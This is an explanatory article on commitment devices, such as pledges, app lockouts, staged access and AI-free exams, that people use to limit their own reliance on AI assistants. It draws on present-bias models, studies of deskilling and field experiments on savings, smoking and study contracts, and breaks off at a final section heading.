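# Commitment devices for limiting reliance on AI assistants

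## What commitment devices are and why people want them for AI

A commitment device is an arrangement that a person or institution makes now to restrict or penalize some of their own later choices. Examples include a savings account that stays locked until a set date and software that blocks its owner from social media during working hours. Students, teachers and doctors have begun to consider similar arrangements for AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer questions and write text or code on request. They worry that people who let an assistant do most of the work will lose abilities they want to keep.

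Suppose a student in an intermediate programming course writes down a rule early in the term: when she is stuck on an error, she will work on it for 30 minutes before asking an AI assistant, and then she will ask for an explanation rather than corrected code. She follows the rule for some weeks, but the night before an assignment is due, with several errors left, she pastes the whole assignment into the assistant and submits what comes back. For *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI*, Padiyath, Shen and Ericson (2026) collected rules like this from a Python class, and some students who valued their rules still dropped them under deadline pressure.

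### What counts as a commitment device

Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, attach two conditions to the definition of a commitment device. It must mainly help people carry out their own plans when they themselves are the most likely to upset them, and it must not be meant to influence anyone else. A person's motive for the arrangement therefore matters as much as its terms. For example, cancelling an AI subscription is a commitment if a programmer does it to make himself debug by hand, but not if he does it to save the fee.

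A nudge steers people by changing how options are laid out, without forbidding any of them or much changing the incentives for choosing each one, and it has to be easy to avoid. A tutoring program that opens in a "hints" mode, with full answers one click away, is a nudge. Its designer chose it, and the user may never notice it, whereas people enter a commitment device knowingly, to make it harder to change their minds later.

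Rules that others impose differ from commitment devices. When a school bans AI from an examination, its students have not bound themselves and may not share the school's aim. A student who picks the course because of that examination, however, has chosen the restriction. Some schemes combine imposed rules with self-commitment. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (Meenakshi V, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) describes an online course in India that learners could enter only during two-hour windows they had booked beforehand. The platform required the booking, but the learners chose the hour and so committed themselves to it.

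A plain resolution doesn't remove any later option or make it harder to choose. Bryan and colleagues cite a study that followed 3,000 people who made resolutions in 2007. Of these, 52% were confident they would succeed and 12% did.

### Hard and soft commitment

Devices differ in how hard they are to break. A hard commitment removes an option or carries a material penalty, as when savers forfeit their interest after missing a monthly deposit. A soft commitment relies on a promise, a plan or a reminder. Bryan and colleagues give the example of a separate savings account labeled "Hawaiian Vacation". The difference is one of degree, and the programming student's written rule is near the soft end, close to a plain resolution.

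Stricter commitment devices are not always more effective. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) contrasts Apple's Screen Time, where users can dismiss a time limit by pressing "Ignore Limit", with Freedom, a program that blocks websites and offers no override. People tolerate limits they can dismiss, but they get round them. Blocks with no override help people reach their goals, but often frustrate them so much that they abandon the software. Blocking software also tends to block things its users still need, such as educational videos on YouTube. This problem is likely to be worse with an AI assistant, because the same assistant will explain a concept as readily as it will do the homework.

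The earlier plan may also have been wrong. Bryan and colleagues imagine a runner who signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks during a ten-mile training session. Halfway through, she may know better how hard running is for her, and then the contract makes her worse off. A student without access to her assistant might likewise discover at midnight that the error comes from a faulty installation and that she would learn nothing useful from fixing it.

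### Present bias, and whether people foresee it

Economists usually explain lapses like the student's by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, which leads people to drop plans they made in advance. A study plan made on Monday for Wednesday is sincere, as Meenakshi V and colleagues put it, but on Wednesday the effort is immediate and the certificate is still far away.

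This differs from ordinary impatience, as O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) show with some arithmetic in *Present Bias*. If Johnny cares 1 percent more about each day than about the next, the difference compounds over a year until he cares roughly 40 times as much about today as about the same date next year, and nobody is like that. So a person with any noticeable preference for today over tomorrow must be treating today as special.

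AI assistants make this bias easy to act on. Finding an error yourself is unpleasant now and the skill takes months to build, while an assistant answers in seconds.

Economists call people who foresee their own present bias sophisticated, and those who don't naive. In lecture slides, Laibson (2018) gives the example of two smokers. The sophisticated one admits that she won't quit next week, though she wishes she would. The naive one is sure that she will, after failing for many years. Only the sophisticated smoker has a reason to want a commitment device. Most people probably fall somewhere between the two, since models with at least some naivety seem to fit behaviour better, according to O'Donoghue and Rabin. Such a person may accept a device but choose one too weak to prevent a lapse, which is perhaps what the programming student did. Take-up, the share of people who accept a device when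 offered one, is therefore a poor guide to how many would benefit from one.

Foreseeing a lapse in self-control can even make it happen sooner. In *Doing It Now or Later*, Rabin and O'Donoghue (1999) modelled people who must do something exactly once, and found that sophisticated people put off unpleasant tasks less than naive people do but take immediate rewards even sooner. If that carries over to the 30-minute rule, a student who knows she will give in at minute 20 may see little point in holding out until then.

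Present bias may not be the only explanation, and O'Donoghue and Rabin themselves warn against assuming it explains every commitment. The student may have misjudged how long the assignment would take, in which case starting earlier would help her more than a lock on the assistant.

### Four things that reliance on AI could cost

People who want to limit their use of AI may fear quite different losses, and a device that guards against one can be useless against another.

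Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone already had, because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. It can happen without modern AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated accounting software for more than a decade. When they no longer had the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In a US survey published in June 2026, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried that they would lose their skills by relying too much on AI.

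Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, think this is almost certain to happen when learners hand over their practice entirely, since people acquire skills through practice. They are less worried about basic abilities such as working memory and selective attention, which training appears to change very little in either direction. The term has spread fastest in medicine, but the argument that never-skilling happens there still rests on learning theory and studies of other occupations. The doctors who introduced the term to the field concede that there is no direct evidence from medical training, according to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*. The difference between losing a skill and never acquiring it affects the choice of commitment device, because an expert may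 only need regular practice to maintain a skill, whereas a novice first needs a stretch of work without AI to acquire it.

People can lose the habit of judging for themselves even while they keep the skill. A doctor may be able to list the possible causes of a patient's chest pain but stop doing so because a list is already on the screen. That list is not trivial, since in 42.6 million visits to US emergency departments for chest pain, only 5.1% of patients turned out to have acute coronary syndrome (the group of conditions that includes heart attacks), and more than half had a problem outside the heart. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) emphasizes the first unaided attempt, because that is when a clinician starts to form a judgment. A clinician who skips it compares explanations instead of building them. The better-known danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept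 a machine's advice without checking it, even when it is wrong. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, divides it into two kinds of error: people miss a problem because no alert appeared, or they let bad advice replace their own correct judgment.

People may also lose the willingness to persist with problems they are able to solve. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to separate willingness from ability by giving participants a button to skip a problem and telling them that wrong answers carried no penalty, so that skipping reflected a decision to stop trying. In their first experiment, people who had just lost access to an AI skipped 20% of fraction problems, against 11% for people who had never had it. But the groups may have differed in ability, and a larger replication that addressed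 this found skip rates of 10% and 7%, a gap that chance could explain. The loss of performance held up better in the replication, where people who had lost the AI solved 71% of the problems and the others solved 77%, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations (SD). An SD effect measures a difference against the normal spread of scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

### Why unaided performance is the measure

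Unaided performance is how well a person does a task without the AI. Work done with the AI cannot reveal these losses, because it reflects the person and the machine together. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist, told Scientific American that people are "borrowing skills from the AI". In a trial at the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. The assisted half averaged 50% and the rest 67%, a gap that the finished code alone would not have shown.

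Switching the AI off only partly tests a person's habit of judging. The test also has to include cases where the AI is on and mistaken, because nobody else will do the checking then.

Being able to perform without AI matters more where somebody has to take over when the system fails, or decide whether its answer is good enough to act on. Greengrass argues for testing clinicians periodically without AI for that reason. For some other skills, unaided performance seems not to matter if AI will always be available. Satellite navigation has eroded people's ability to find their way, and many of them accept the trade.

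### Why abstaining is costly

By late 2026, AI assistants are so capable and common that people give up real benefits by doing without them. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) cite estimates that more than a billion people use generative AI. An assistant can write complete code for a homework assignment in moments, and a language model has outperformed physicians in several experiments on diagnosing and managing cases.

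So a student who holds back gives up marks as well as time. Fortune (2026) reports that even high-achieving students feel pressure to use a technology that demonstrably improves their grades. This can become a collective trap, in which each person adopts something because others have, though many would prefer that nobody did. Holding back is also tiring. Padiyath and colleagues point out that a personal rule requires self-control at hundreds of separate decisions, while unrestricted use requires none. In Chalkidis and Søgaard's view, the companies that sell assistants also have no apparent economic incentive to encourage people to disengage.

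Limiting AI use may sometimes lose less time than it seems. In the Anthropic trial, engineers with an assistant finished only about two minutes sooner, partly because several of them spent up to 11 minutes writing queries, and the difference was not statistically significant. But that assistant answered questions in a sidebar, and one that carries out whole tasks by itself would probably save more time.

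### The devices under discussion

Most assistants offer on-demand access, which means users can get help at any time. With paced access, the system or a rule sets the timing or amount of help. Most of the devices below replace on-demand access with paced access, for periods ranging from an hour to years.

| Device | What it does | Who binds whom | How easily undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pledge | Sets a rule, such as 30 minutes of trying first | People bind themselves | At once, at the price of some discomfort |
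| App lockout | Blocks the assistant at set hours or after a set amount of use | People bind themselves, through software | With one tap if there is an override; otherwise by using another device |
| Delayed help | Holds back answers for a time, or until the user has made an attempt | Users bind themselves, or a teacher or designer binds them | By opening a different assistant |
| AI-free day | Reserves fixed days for work without AI | A person or a team binds itself | Easily alone; less easily when colleagues notice |
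| AI-free exam | Tests people under supervision without AI | A school or employer binds candidates | Hardly at all in the room; it blocks nothing beforehand |
| Staged access for trainees | Withholds AI until trainees show they can work without it | A school, hospital or profession binds trainees | With difficulty on official systems; easily on a private phone |
| Agreement among schools or firms | Has all members hold back from some use of AI | Institutions bind themselves and one another | By leaving, or by cheating if nobody checks |

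Nearly every device in the table is vulnerable to substitutes. A saver cannot get at locked money through another bank, but a student who has blocked one assistant can open a second in the same browser. The AI-free exam avoids this problem because it doesn't restrict AI use in the weeks before it. It makes the consequences of not having learned worse, but those consequences come later, and present bias leads people to give them less weight. The students in Padiyath and colleagues' course had two supervised midterms without AI ahead of them, and some still abandoned their rules.

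The main advocates of staged access are in medicine, and they disagree about timing. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that hospitals should perhaps restrict AI tools until trainees have basic clinical competence. Cottingham (2026) reports in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* that Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore also wants students to demonstrate independent reasoning first, whereas the University of Cincinnati gives its medical students AI exercises from the first year. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) describes guidance for a milder version of delayed help, which tells students to think for themselves before checking the AI but has no means of enforcement.

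Agreements among schools or firms to limit AI use only partly fit the economists' definition, which excludes arrangements meant to influence others. A school that signs one wants its rivals to limit their use too. But signing also restricts the school's own later choices, and in a collective trap it may be willing to sign only if the others do.

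## Models of self-control when an AI can do the work

Whether a lock on an AI assistant helps depends on why people use the assistant against their own plans. Economists have two main explanations. In the first, people change their minds when it is time to do the work. In the second, they may well keep to the plan, but doing so is unpleasant while an easier option is available. Only in the second can an assistant leave someone worse off even if they never use it.

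### Present bias in numbers

Rabin and O'Donoghue model present bias with two numbers. Somebody who expects payoffs u₀ now, u₁ next period, u₂ the period after and so on values them today at

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here δ (delta) is an ordinary discount factor, which shrinks payoffs a little more for each period of delay. The factor β (beta) lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks all future payoffs by the same proportion. A person has no present bias when β equals 1. If β is lower, the person still compares payoffs at two future dates as someone without present bias would, until the earlier date arrives.

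The programming student from the earlier example has a β of 0.6, and we can ignore δ by setting it to 1. Doing an exercise without help takes 10 units of effort on the day and brings skill worth 14 units later. Having the assistant do it takes no effort and teaches her nothing. A week ahead, both the effort and the skill lie in the future, so the exercise is worth 0.6 × (14 − 10) = 2.4 to her, and she plans to do it herself. On the day, the effort counts in full, while the skill counts for 0.6 × 14 = 8.4. This is less than the 10 units of effort, so she uses the assistant.

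A penalty for using the AI would hold her to the plan if she felt it immediately and it exceeded the shortfall of 1.6. If the charge arrives on next month's card bill, she discounts it by β too, so it has to exceed 1.6 / 0.6, or about 2.67.

Her two selves disagree about what is good for her, so judging her welfare means choosing between them. O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that economists have no agreed criterion, but they would use the long-run view, which means setting β to 1. Doing the exercise is then worth 4 to her, and skipping it is worth 0.

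Now suppose she knows she is present-biased but thinks her β is 0.65. She predicts that the skill will feel worth 9.1 on the day, a shortfall of 0.9, so she sets herself a penalty of 1. The actual shortfall is 1.6, so she uses the AI, incurs the penalty and ends at −1, worse off than if she had set no penalty.

*Futile Attempts at Self-Control* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2009) shows that this problem extends beyond the numbers in this example. People who pay for their own penalty choose the smallest one they expect to work, so anyone even slightly too optimistic about their self-control chooses one that fails. Up to a point, a more accurate belief about one's own self-control increases the loss. If the student believed her β was 0.75, she would see no need for a penalty and lose nothing. At 0.70 she would set a penalty just above 0.2 and lose that amount, and at 0.61 she would lose almost 1.5.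 She would gain 4 only if her belief were exactly right.

This result depends on penalties that people can tune finely and a choice that is all or nothing. If an app offers only a few round sums, someone with nearly accurate self-knowledge will often pick one that is big enough. And a student who can use the assistant for half an exercise may use it less under a weak penalty, even if she doesn't stop. So I don't expect self-knowledge to backfire as neatly in practice. Still, the underlying mistake seems common. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) describes a savings experiment in which 55 percent of clients defaulted on plans whose penalties they had picked themselves.

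### Why a standard model has no room for a lock

If the student's β is 1, the problem disappears, because on the day she compares 14 with 10 and does the exercise. More generally, people without a self-control problem use an AI only if doing so raises the value of their whole future, including whatever they fail to learn. Because having the AI available can't hurt them, they gain nothing from a lock that removes it. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) starts from this benchmark, and anyone who argues for self-imposed limits on AI has to say which part of it fails.

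People can try less hard once they have an assistant without lacking self-control. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models a user who takes the future value of skill into account. This user puts in more effort at low skill than a short-sighted one does, but still reduces that effort as the AI's help grows. A student who stops debugging by hand might therefore be making a sensible trade, in which case a lock on the assistant would only get in her way.

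Present bias can give a student a reason to lock herself out of an AI assistant, for example by deleting it. But the lock helps only if she would otherwise give in and let the assistant do the exercise.

### When an unused AI does harm

Fudenberg and Levine reach a different answer by assuming that resisting temptation itself lowers utility. In their model, a junior researcher chooses between two projects in each period. A short project yields 1 immediately if it succeeds. A long project yields nothing now and a larger amount next period, worth G after discounting. G is greater than 1, so the long project is better for anyone who feels no temptation.

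The researcher starts with low human capital, meaning little skill. She succeeds with a probability of, say, 0.4 when she works alone and 0.8 when she uses the AI. But a period of working alone also lets her move to high human capital, where she always succeeds, while a period of using the AI leaves her skill unchanged.

Temptation enters through a cost that she pays whenever she passes up immediate reward:

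cost = α × (best immediate payoff available − immediate payoff of her choice)²

The number α (alpha) measures how severe her self-control problem is. The long project yields nothing now, so choosing it means giving up the best immediate payoff. Without AI, that payoff is 0.4, her chance of success on a short project. Once the AI is available, it is 0.8. The self-control cost grows with the square of the payoff she gives up, so it quadruples, and she bears this cost whether or not she uses the AI.

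With G at 2 and α at 0.9, the model's formulas give these payoffs for a single period:

| Researcher's situation | Short project alone | Long project alone | Short project with AI | Long project with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 1 | 1.1 | not used | not used |
| Unskilled, no AI available | 0.4 | 0.656 | – | – |
| Unskilled, AI available | 0.256 | 0.224 | 0.8 | 1.024 |

For example, the long project alone is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 before subtracting the disutility of resisting. That disutility is 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.144 without AI and 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.576 with it.

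Her choice then depends on her patience. Fudenberg and Levine average her payoffs over time, giving the current period a weight of 1 − δ and all later periods a combined weight of δ. Suppose δ is 0.95. If a lock removes the AI, she does the long project alone, becomes skilled and gets 1.1 in every later period, for an average of 0.05 × 0.656 + 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.078. If the AI is available, using it forever would give her an average of 1.024. She does better by working alone and becoming skilled, but her first period is now worth only 0.256, so her average is 1.058. The AI's presence lowers her average by 0.02 even though she never uses it.

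The lock can make a less patient researcher worse off. At a δ of 0.8, she uses the AI on long projects and gets 1.024, but with the lock she would get 0.2 × 0.656 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 1.011. She gives up skill by using the AI, but this is the right choice given how little weight she puts on later periods.

| Discount factor δ | What she does when AI is available | Average value with AI | Average value with a lock |
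|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Long projects with AI; stays unskilled | 1.024 | 1.011 |
| 0.87 | Long projects with AI; stays unskilled | 1.024 | 1.042 |
| 0.95 | Works alone and becomes skilled | 1.058 | 1.078 |

The middle row is perhaps the closest to what people who ask for a lock describe. When δ is 0.87, the researcher uses the AI but would be better off with it locked. Working alone with the AI in reach would bring her only 0.990 because she would have to resist using it, so she gives in. The lock removes the need to resist. The same is true for any δ between about 0.829 and 0.910. Above that range, she never uses the AI even without the lock, but the lock still helps. Below it, the lock makes her worse off.

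These comparisons hold G at 2. Because G is already discounted, the long project's undiscounted prize must be 2.5 when δ is 0.8 and about 2.11 when δ is 0.95. The comparisons therefore isolate the effect of how much she cares about becoming skilled, and don't show what would happen if the same person with the same projects became more patient.

### Four ways AI changes what people learn

Fudenberg and Levine name four effects. The first, blowing off, occurs in the case above where δ is 0.8. The researcher still pursues the long project but hands it to the AI, and so never learns to do it.

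In discouragement, the AI also changes which project she picks. If α is raised to 1.5, she would still choose the long project without AI, since it is worth 0.56 to her and the short one 0.4. With AI, the short project is worth 0.8 and the long one only 0.64, because passing up an immediate 0.8 has become so unpleasant. If her δ is below about 0.76, she settles for short projects done by the AI. A lock would help her as long as δ is above about 0.55, so some fairly impatient people would benefit too.

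Reversal, the odd result in the table for a δ of 0.95, means that the availability of AI changes the researcher's choice between two options that don't involve it. Without AI, her first project is a long one, worth 0.656 against 0.4 for the short one. With AI available, she works alone but switches to the short project, worth 0.256 against 0.224 for the long one. Fudenberg and Levine prove that this can happen only when α lies between (G − 1)/(2 × 0.8 − 0.4) and (G − 1)/0.4, or between 0.833 and 2.5 here. Within that range, it does happen if working alone and becoming skilled is worth more than the best use of the AI. Both conditions hold, since α is 0.9 and the two options are worth 1.058 and 1.024 respectively.

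Encouragement is the opposite effect, in which the AI leads someone to acquire a skill she would otherwise have done without. Skill brings temptation in this model because a skilled researcher could always collect an immediate 1. With G = 4, α = 3.6 and δ = 0.95, a researcher without AI does best to stay unskilled and keep doing long projects, for an average value of 1.024. She can bear the temptation because she turns down only 0.4 each time. The AI raises that amount to 0.8, which makes becoming skilled the better choice, and her average value falls to 0.941.

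A lock would make this last researcher happier but leave her without the skill. In the model, a good device is one that improves the researcher's own welfare, and that aim can conflict with using commitment devices to preserve human ability. This is a special case, though. At high patience and with these success rates, Fudenberg and Levine's condition for it requires G to exceed 3.75, so the delayed reward has to be large.

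### How much depends on the assumptions

The paper proves its results without estimating α or any other quantity from data, so they depend heavily on its assumptions.

The reversal in the projects' order depends on the square in the cost formula. If the cost were α times the gap, a more tempting option would make every unaided project worse by the same amount, so their order would not change. With α at 0.9, the long project would beat the short one by 0.04 whether or not the AI was available. The lock would still help, however. At a δ of 0.95, the researcher would average 1.067 with the lock and 1.049 without it, and would not use the AI in either case. The argument that an unused assistant can do harm therefore requires resistance to have a cost, but does not depend on the particular formula for that cost.

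Some laboratory evidence suggests that resisting temptation is a burden even for people who succeed. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, asked people to rank sets of options that did or didn't give access to a tempting story. Between a quarter and a third ranked them in a way that suggests they expected to resist the story but would rather not have to. When some of these people were given access to the story, virtually all resisted. Present bias can't easily explain their rankings, because people who expect to resist have no lapse to prevent. Most participants didn't fit this pattern, and a story in a laboratory is a much milder temptation than an assistant that will finish tonight's homework, so the experiment is better evidence that the burden exists than of how large it is.

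The model also assumes that AI does the whole task and teaches nothing. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that it can't capture a well-designed AI tutor that improves exam results. In *Cognitive Delegation in Childhood*, Wei and Zhou (2026) model present-biased children who can either attempt a problem before asking AI for an explanation or submit an answer that the AI wrote. In their model, the first kind of use is beneficial, and the second does more damage the younger the child is. Whether access helps on balance can then depend on what they call governance, meaning how far parents, schools and software design keep the child working. If they are right, a lock on all AI use would block the beneficial kind too, and a rule about when to ask and what to ask for would be better targeted.

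Experts get nothing from AI in the basic model, because they already succeed every time. In the more general version, experts can use AI but never do, because it is still assumed to make them less likely to succeed. Where AI does help experts, a permanent lock would keep denying them that help after they had learned the skill it was meant to protect. This favors locks that open once the user is skilled, and Fudenberg and Levine suggest training rules and staged access.

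A better AI weakens the case for a lock in another way. If the AI's chance of success rises from 0.8 to 0.95 and nothing else changes, the researcher with a δ of 0.95, who previously ignored the AI, now uses it and averages 1.088. A lock would lower her average to 1.078. Skill is worth less to her because it adds little to what the AI can do. But in the model, skill counts only for the output it produces, not for taking over when the system fails or catching its mistakes.

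The speed of learning matters at least as much. In the basic model, one period of unaided work makes the researcher an expert. The general version allows for slower learning. If each period of unaided work gives her only a one-in-ten chance of becoming an expert, then at a δ of 0.95 she now uses the AI, and a lock would cut her average from 1.024 to 0.947. At a δ of 0.99, the lock helps again, raising her average to 1.059. For a skill that takes years to build, a lock helps only people who are very patient or whose employer or school makes up for their impatience.

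Skills that fade create a similar problem. Fudenberg and Levine give an example without temptation. When working unaided, a novice has an even chance of becoming an expert, and an expert has an even chance of remaining one. Even the most patient person uses the AI if its success rate is above the average of the novice's and the expert's. With the rates used here, that average is 0.7 and the AI's rate is 0.8, so this person uses the AI.

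The models above all concern an individual's self-control. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) instead model the erosion of knowledge that people produce together, a harm that no individual has much reason to take into account.

### What a lock gives up

So far the student has known in advance how much effort the exercise would take. Suppose instead that the effort is 10 on an ordinary day and 20 on a bad one, when she is ill or the software installation is broken, and that one day in five is bad. The skill is still worth 14 and her β is still 0.6. Without a commitment device, she always uses the AI and gets 0. With a lock, she always does the exercise, gaining 4 on ordinary days and losing 6 on bad ones, for an average gain of 2. That average would fall to zero if two days in five were bad.

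A penalty of 2 does better because it keeps her working on ordinary days but still lets her use the AI on bad days, when she accepts the penalty. Her average is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, close to the 3.2 she would get if she worked on every ordinary day and used the AI on bad days without a penalty. So the strictest device isn't the best one here, provided she sets the penalty high enough.

She could reach 3.2 if the lock could recognize a bad day and open by itself. But usually only she knows what kind of day it is, and on an ordinary evening she has an incentive to call it a bad one. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study this problem for saving in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*. People in their model privately learn how badly they need money now, and are also tempted to overspend. The best device would fix their spending completely if there were no uncertainty, and leave every option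 open if there were no temptation. With both, the best device always includes a minimum amount that people must save.

The argument depends on whether real need could explain a person's spending. A person with a β of 0.6 behaves like an unbiased person whose need is about 1.67 times (1/0.6) as great. When spending is moderate, the need could really be that great, so it's worth allowing some flexibility. But even the greatest possible need wouldn't justify spending above a certain level. Anyone who wants to spend more than that is certainly giving in to temptation, so flexibility there has no value. Amador and colleagues show that the limit should be somewhat below that level, and that it should tighten further as temptation grows.

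The device often needs only the minimum, and people can choose freely above it. This works as long as greater needs don't become rare too abruptly. With a β of 0.6, a need that is 1 percent greater can be at most about 3.5 percent less common, over the range where people are still free to choose. When temptation is mild, nearly any pattern of needs meets this condition. Where the condition fails, a more complicated device does better, such as one that also removes some options in the middle.

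Applied to AI, this suggests a quota of unaided work instead of a ban. The student might commit to doing six of each week's ten exercises alone and use the assistant freely for the rest, so she could still get help with a broken installation at midnight. Amador and colleagues don't discuss this kind of practice, but they suggest that their results may be relevant to minimum-schooling laws. The analogy to saving is imperfect because exercises, unlike dollars, aren't interchangeable. A student could fill her quota with the six easiest, so somebody would have to choose them beforehand.

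Losing flexibility may also explain why so few people buy commitment devices. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, considers someone who has one task to finish and loses $5 for each day of delay. The effort costs $20 on average and ranges from $0 to $40 depending on the day. Even with a β of 0.7 and perfect self-knowledge, this person would rather leave the date open than commit to doing the task on the first day, because waiting for an easy day is worth more than avoiding procrastination.

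Other values of these costs make commitment worthwhile, but the range is narrow. It narrows further if the person believes their β is 0.85, and a $5 price for setting up the contract removes most of what is left. Laibson calls commitment "a hothouse flower" for this reason. The same calculations suggest that people may well accept a device that is free or nearly free, as a limit built into an assistant's settings could be.

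## Field experiments on commitment contracts for saving, health and study

Since the early 2000s, economists have offered commitment devices to savers, smokers, gym users and students, usually choosing at random who would get the offer. These trials produce estimates of two effects that are easy to confuse. The effect on everyone offered a device, including those who turned it down, is what a bank or school would achieve by making the offer. The effect on those who accept is larger, but estimating it takes more assumptions.

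### Savings accounts with a lock

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports an experiment with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and randomly assigned 842 of them to be offered a new account. It paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary account, but clients could not withdraw money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The bank made exceptions only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away. Marketers made the offer to 710 clients, and 202 (28 percent) accepted.

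After a year, the 842 clients assigned to the offer had increased their savings by 411 pesos (about $8) more than the control group, or about 81 percent of what they had held at the start. Ashraf and colleagues estimate a gain of 1,715 pesos for those who opened the account. Since 24 percent of the clients did so, the gain per account holder must be about four times the average if the offer did nothing for the rest.

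These averages are imprecise because a few large savers can move them a lot, and the 411-peso figure is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The researchers also sent marketers to a third group only to encourage saving in ordinary accounts. Clients assigned to the locked account were 6.4 percentage points more likely than this group to increase their savings by more than a fifth, a statistically significant difference.

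Half of the locked accounts never received a deposit after the opening one. The lock kept money in but did not make people add more, and only 2 of the 202 clients arranged automatic transfers. The offer raised savings only among clients who had not been using their existing accounts.

### Smoking and exercise

The same bank later offered smokers a harder commitment. In the trial by Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), smokers deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money to those who passed and gave everyone else's to charity. Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11 percent) signed. They staked an average of about 550 pesos, a fifth of a month's income.

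The researchers tested people again at twelve months, with little notice and no deposits at stake. Smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on how one counts people who didn't take the test. In the control group, 9 to 15 percent passed, so the pass rate was more than a third higher among those offered the contract.

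The effect on those who signed is harder to estimate. Dividing the smallest of these estimates by the take-up rate gives an effect of about 31 percentage points. But only 21 of the 83 signers, or 25 percent, passed at twelve months, so the contract can't have raised their pass rate by 31 points. Either chance inflated the estimate, or the offer also encouraged some smokers who declined it, a possibility Giné and colleagues acknowledge.

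Two-thirds of the signers failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. Of the 29 who passed it, 15 did not pass again at twelve months. One woman, who worked in a bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes, told the researchers she had held out because she was afraid of losing her savings, but she relapsed after about a year.

Royer, Stehr and Sydnor found evidence of longer-lasting effects in a trial at a large US company, reported in *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise* (2015). For four weeks, employees could earn money by using the company gym, at $10 a visit according to Chicago Policy Review's *More Money, More Pounds (Off)*. Some were then offered a contract in which they staked their own money on never going 14 days without a visit. The payments alone had only small lasting effects, but among employees also offered the contract, the researchers could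 still detect a change several years later.

That result covers everyone offered the contract, but only 12 percent signed it. Either the signers changed their habits a great deal, or the offer also affected some people who did not sign.

### Deadlines and study agreements

Of these areas, studying is the closest to learning a skill, and its best-known result has recently failed to replicate. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) tested whether people would set themselves deadlines with penalties for missing them. Of 51 MBA students, 37 did so for their class assignments. In a second experiment, 60 people proofread three texts over three weeks, earning 10 cents for each error they found and losing $1 for each day they were late. People did best with evenly spaced deadlines set by the experimenters, and deadlines they set themselves helped less.

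*Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2026) repeats the proofreading experiment with 120 people at a US university and double the pay. The type of deadline made a negligible difference to errors found, days late and earnings. According to the 2024 manuscript of the replication, 51 of the 120 never submitted even the first text, whereas everyone in the original data finished all three. After accounting for the type of deadline, the time people reported spending on a text was linked to the errors they found in the new data but not in the original data.

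The demand for deadlines did replicate. Of the 40 people in the new experiment who could set their own deadlines, 37 did so for the first two texts. So people may want a commitment device that doesn't help them. Deadlines can even do harm. The manuscript describes another experiment in which people with deadlines did worse, apparently because they left the work until late and misjudged how hard it was.

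A much softer device has the best results in education. Brade, Himmler and colleagues (2024), in *Helping Students to Succeed*, followed 392 business students at a German university of applied sciences for six years. At a lecture in their first week, one randomly chosen group could sign an agreement to take their exams on the recommended schedule. The organizers told them, aloud and in writing, that breaking it would have no consequences. Of the 129 students assigned to the group, 115 came to the lecture, and all of them signed. For seven semesters they got two letters per semester about upcoming exams, one with a copy of the signed agreement.

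*Soft Commitments, Reminders, and Academic Performance* (Himmler, Jäckle and Weinschenk, 2019) had already reported that students offered the agreement signed up for and passed more exams in the first semester. The gains then accumulated. After five years, 72 percent of this group had graduated, compared with 57 percent of the control group. A year later, the gap had narrowed to 11 percentage points as slower students in the control group finished. These figures cover everyone offered the agreement, whether or not they signed. Nearly all of them did, so the five-year effect on signers is only slightly larger, at about 17 points instead of 15.

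Students who had applied to the university late, which Brade and colleagues treat as a sign of procrastination, benefited most. With the agreement, they did as well as early applicants in the control group. The scheme cost less than €3.50 per student per semester.

The evidence that the signature itself helped is weaker. A third group got similar letters but no agreement, and its five-year graduation rate was 6 percentage points above the control group's, which could be due to chance. The agreement therefore seems to have added about 9 points, but each of these estimates has a standard error of about 6 points, so that difference could also be due to chance. Students also signed in a lecture hall among their classmates, and some may have felt pressure to sign.

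Other soft or small commitments in education have not helped. Robinson, Pons and colleagues (2018), in *Some Middle School Students Want Behavior Commitment Devices*, let pupils sign up for a future penalty if their conduct in school didn't improve. Over a third signed up, but their behavior did not change. Brade and colleagues also describe a trial in which students on online courses could commit to a time for watching the lectures. This had no effect at first, and later these students were less likely to persist. The German agreement may have worked better because exams gave students a specific task each semester and they kept receiving letters.

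### People who lose money on their own contracts

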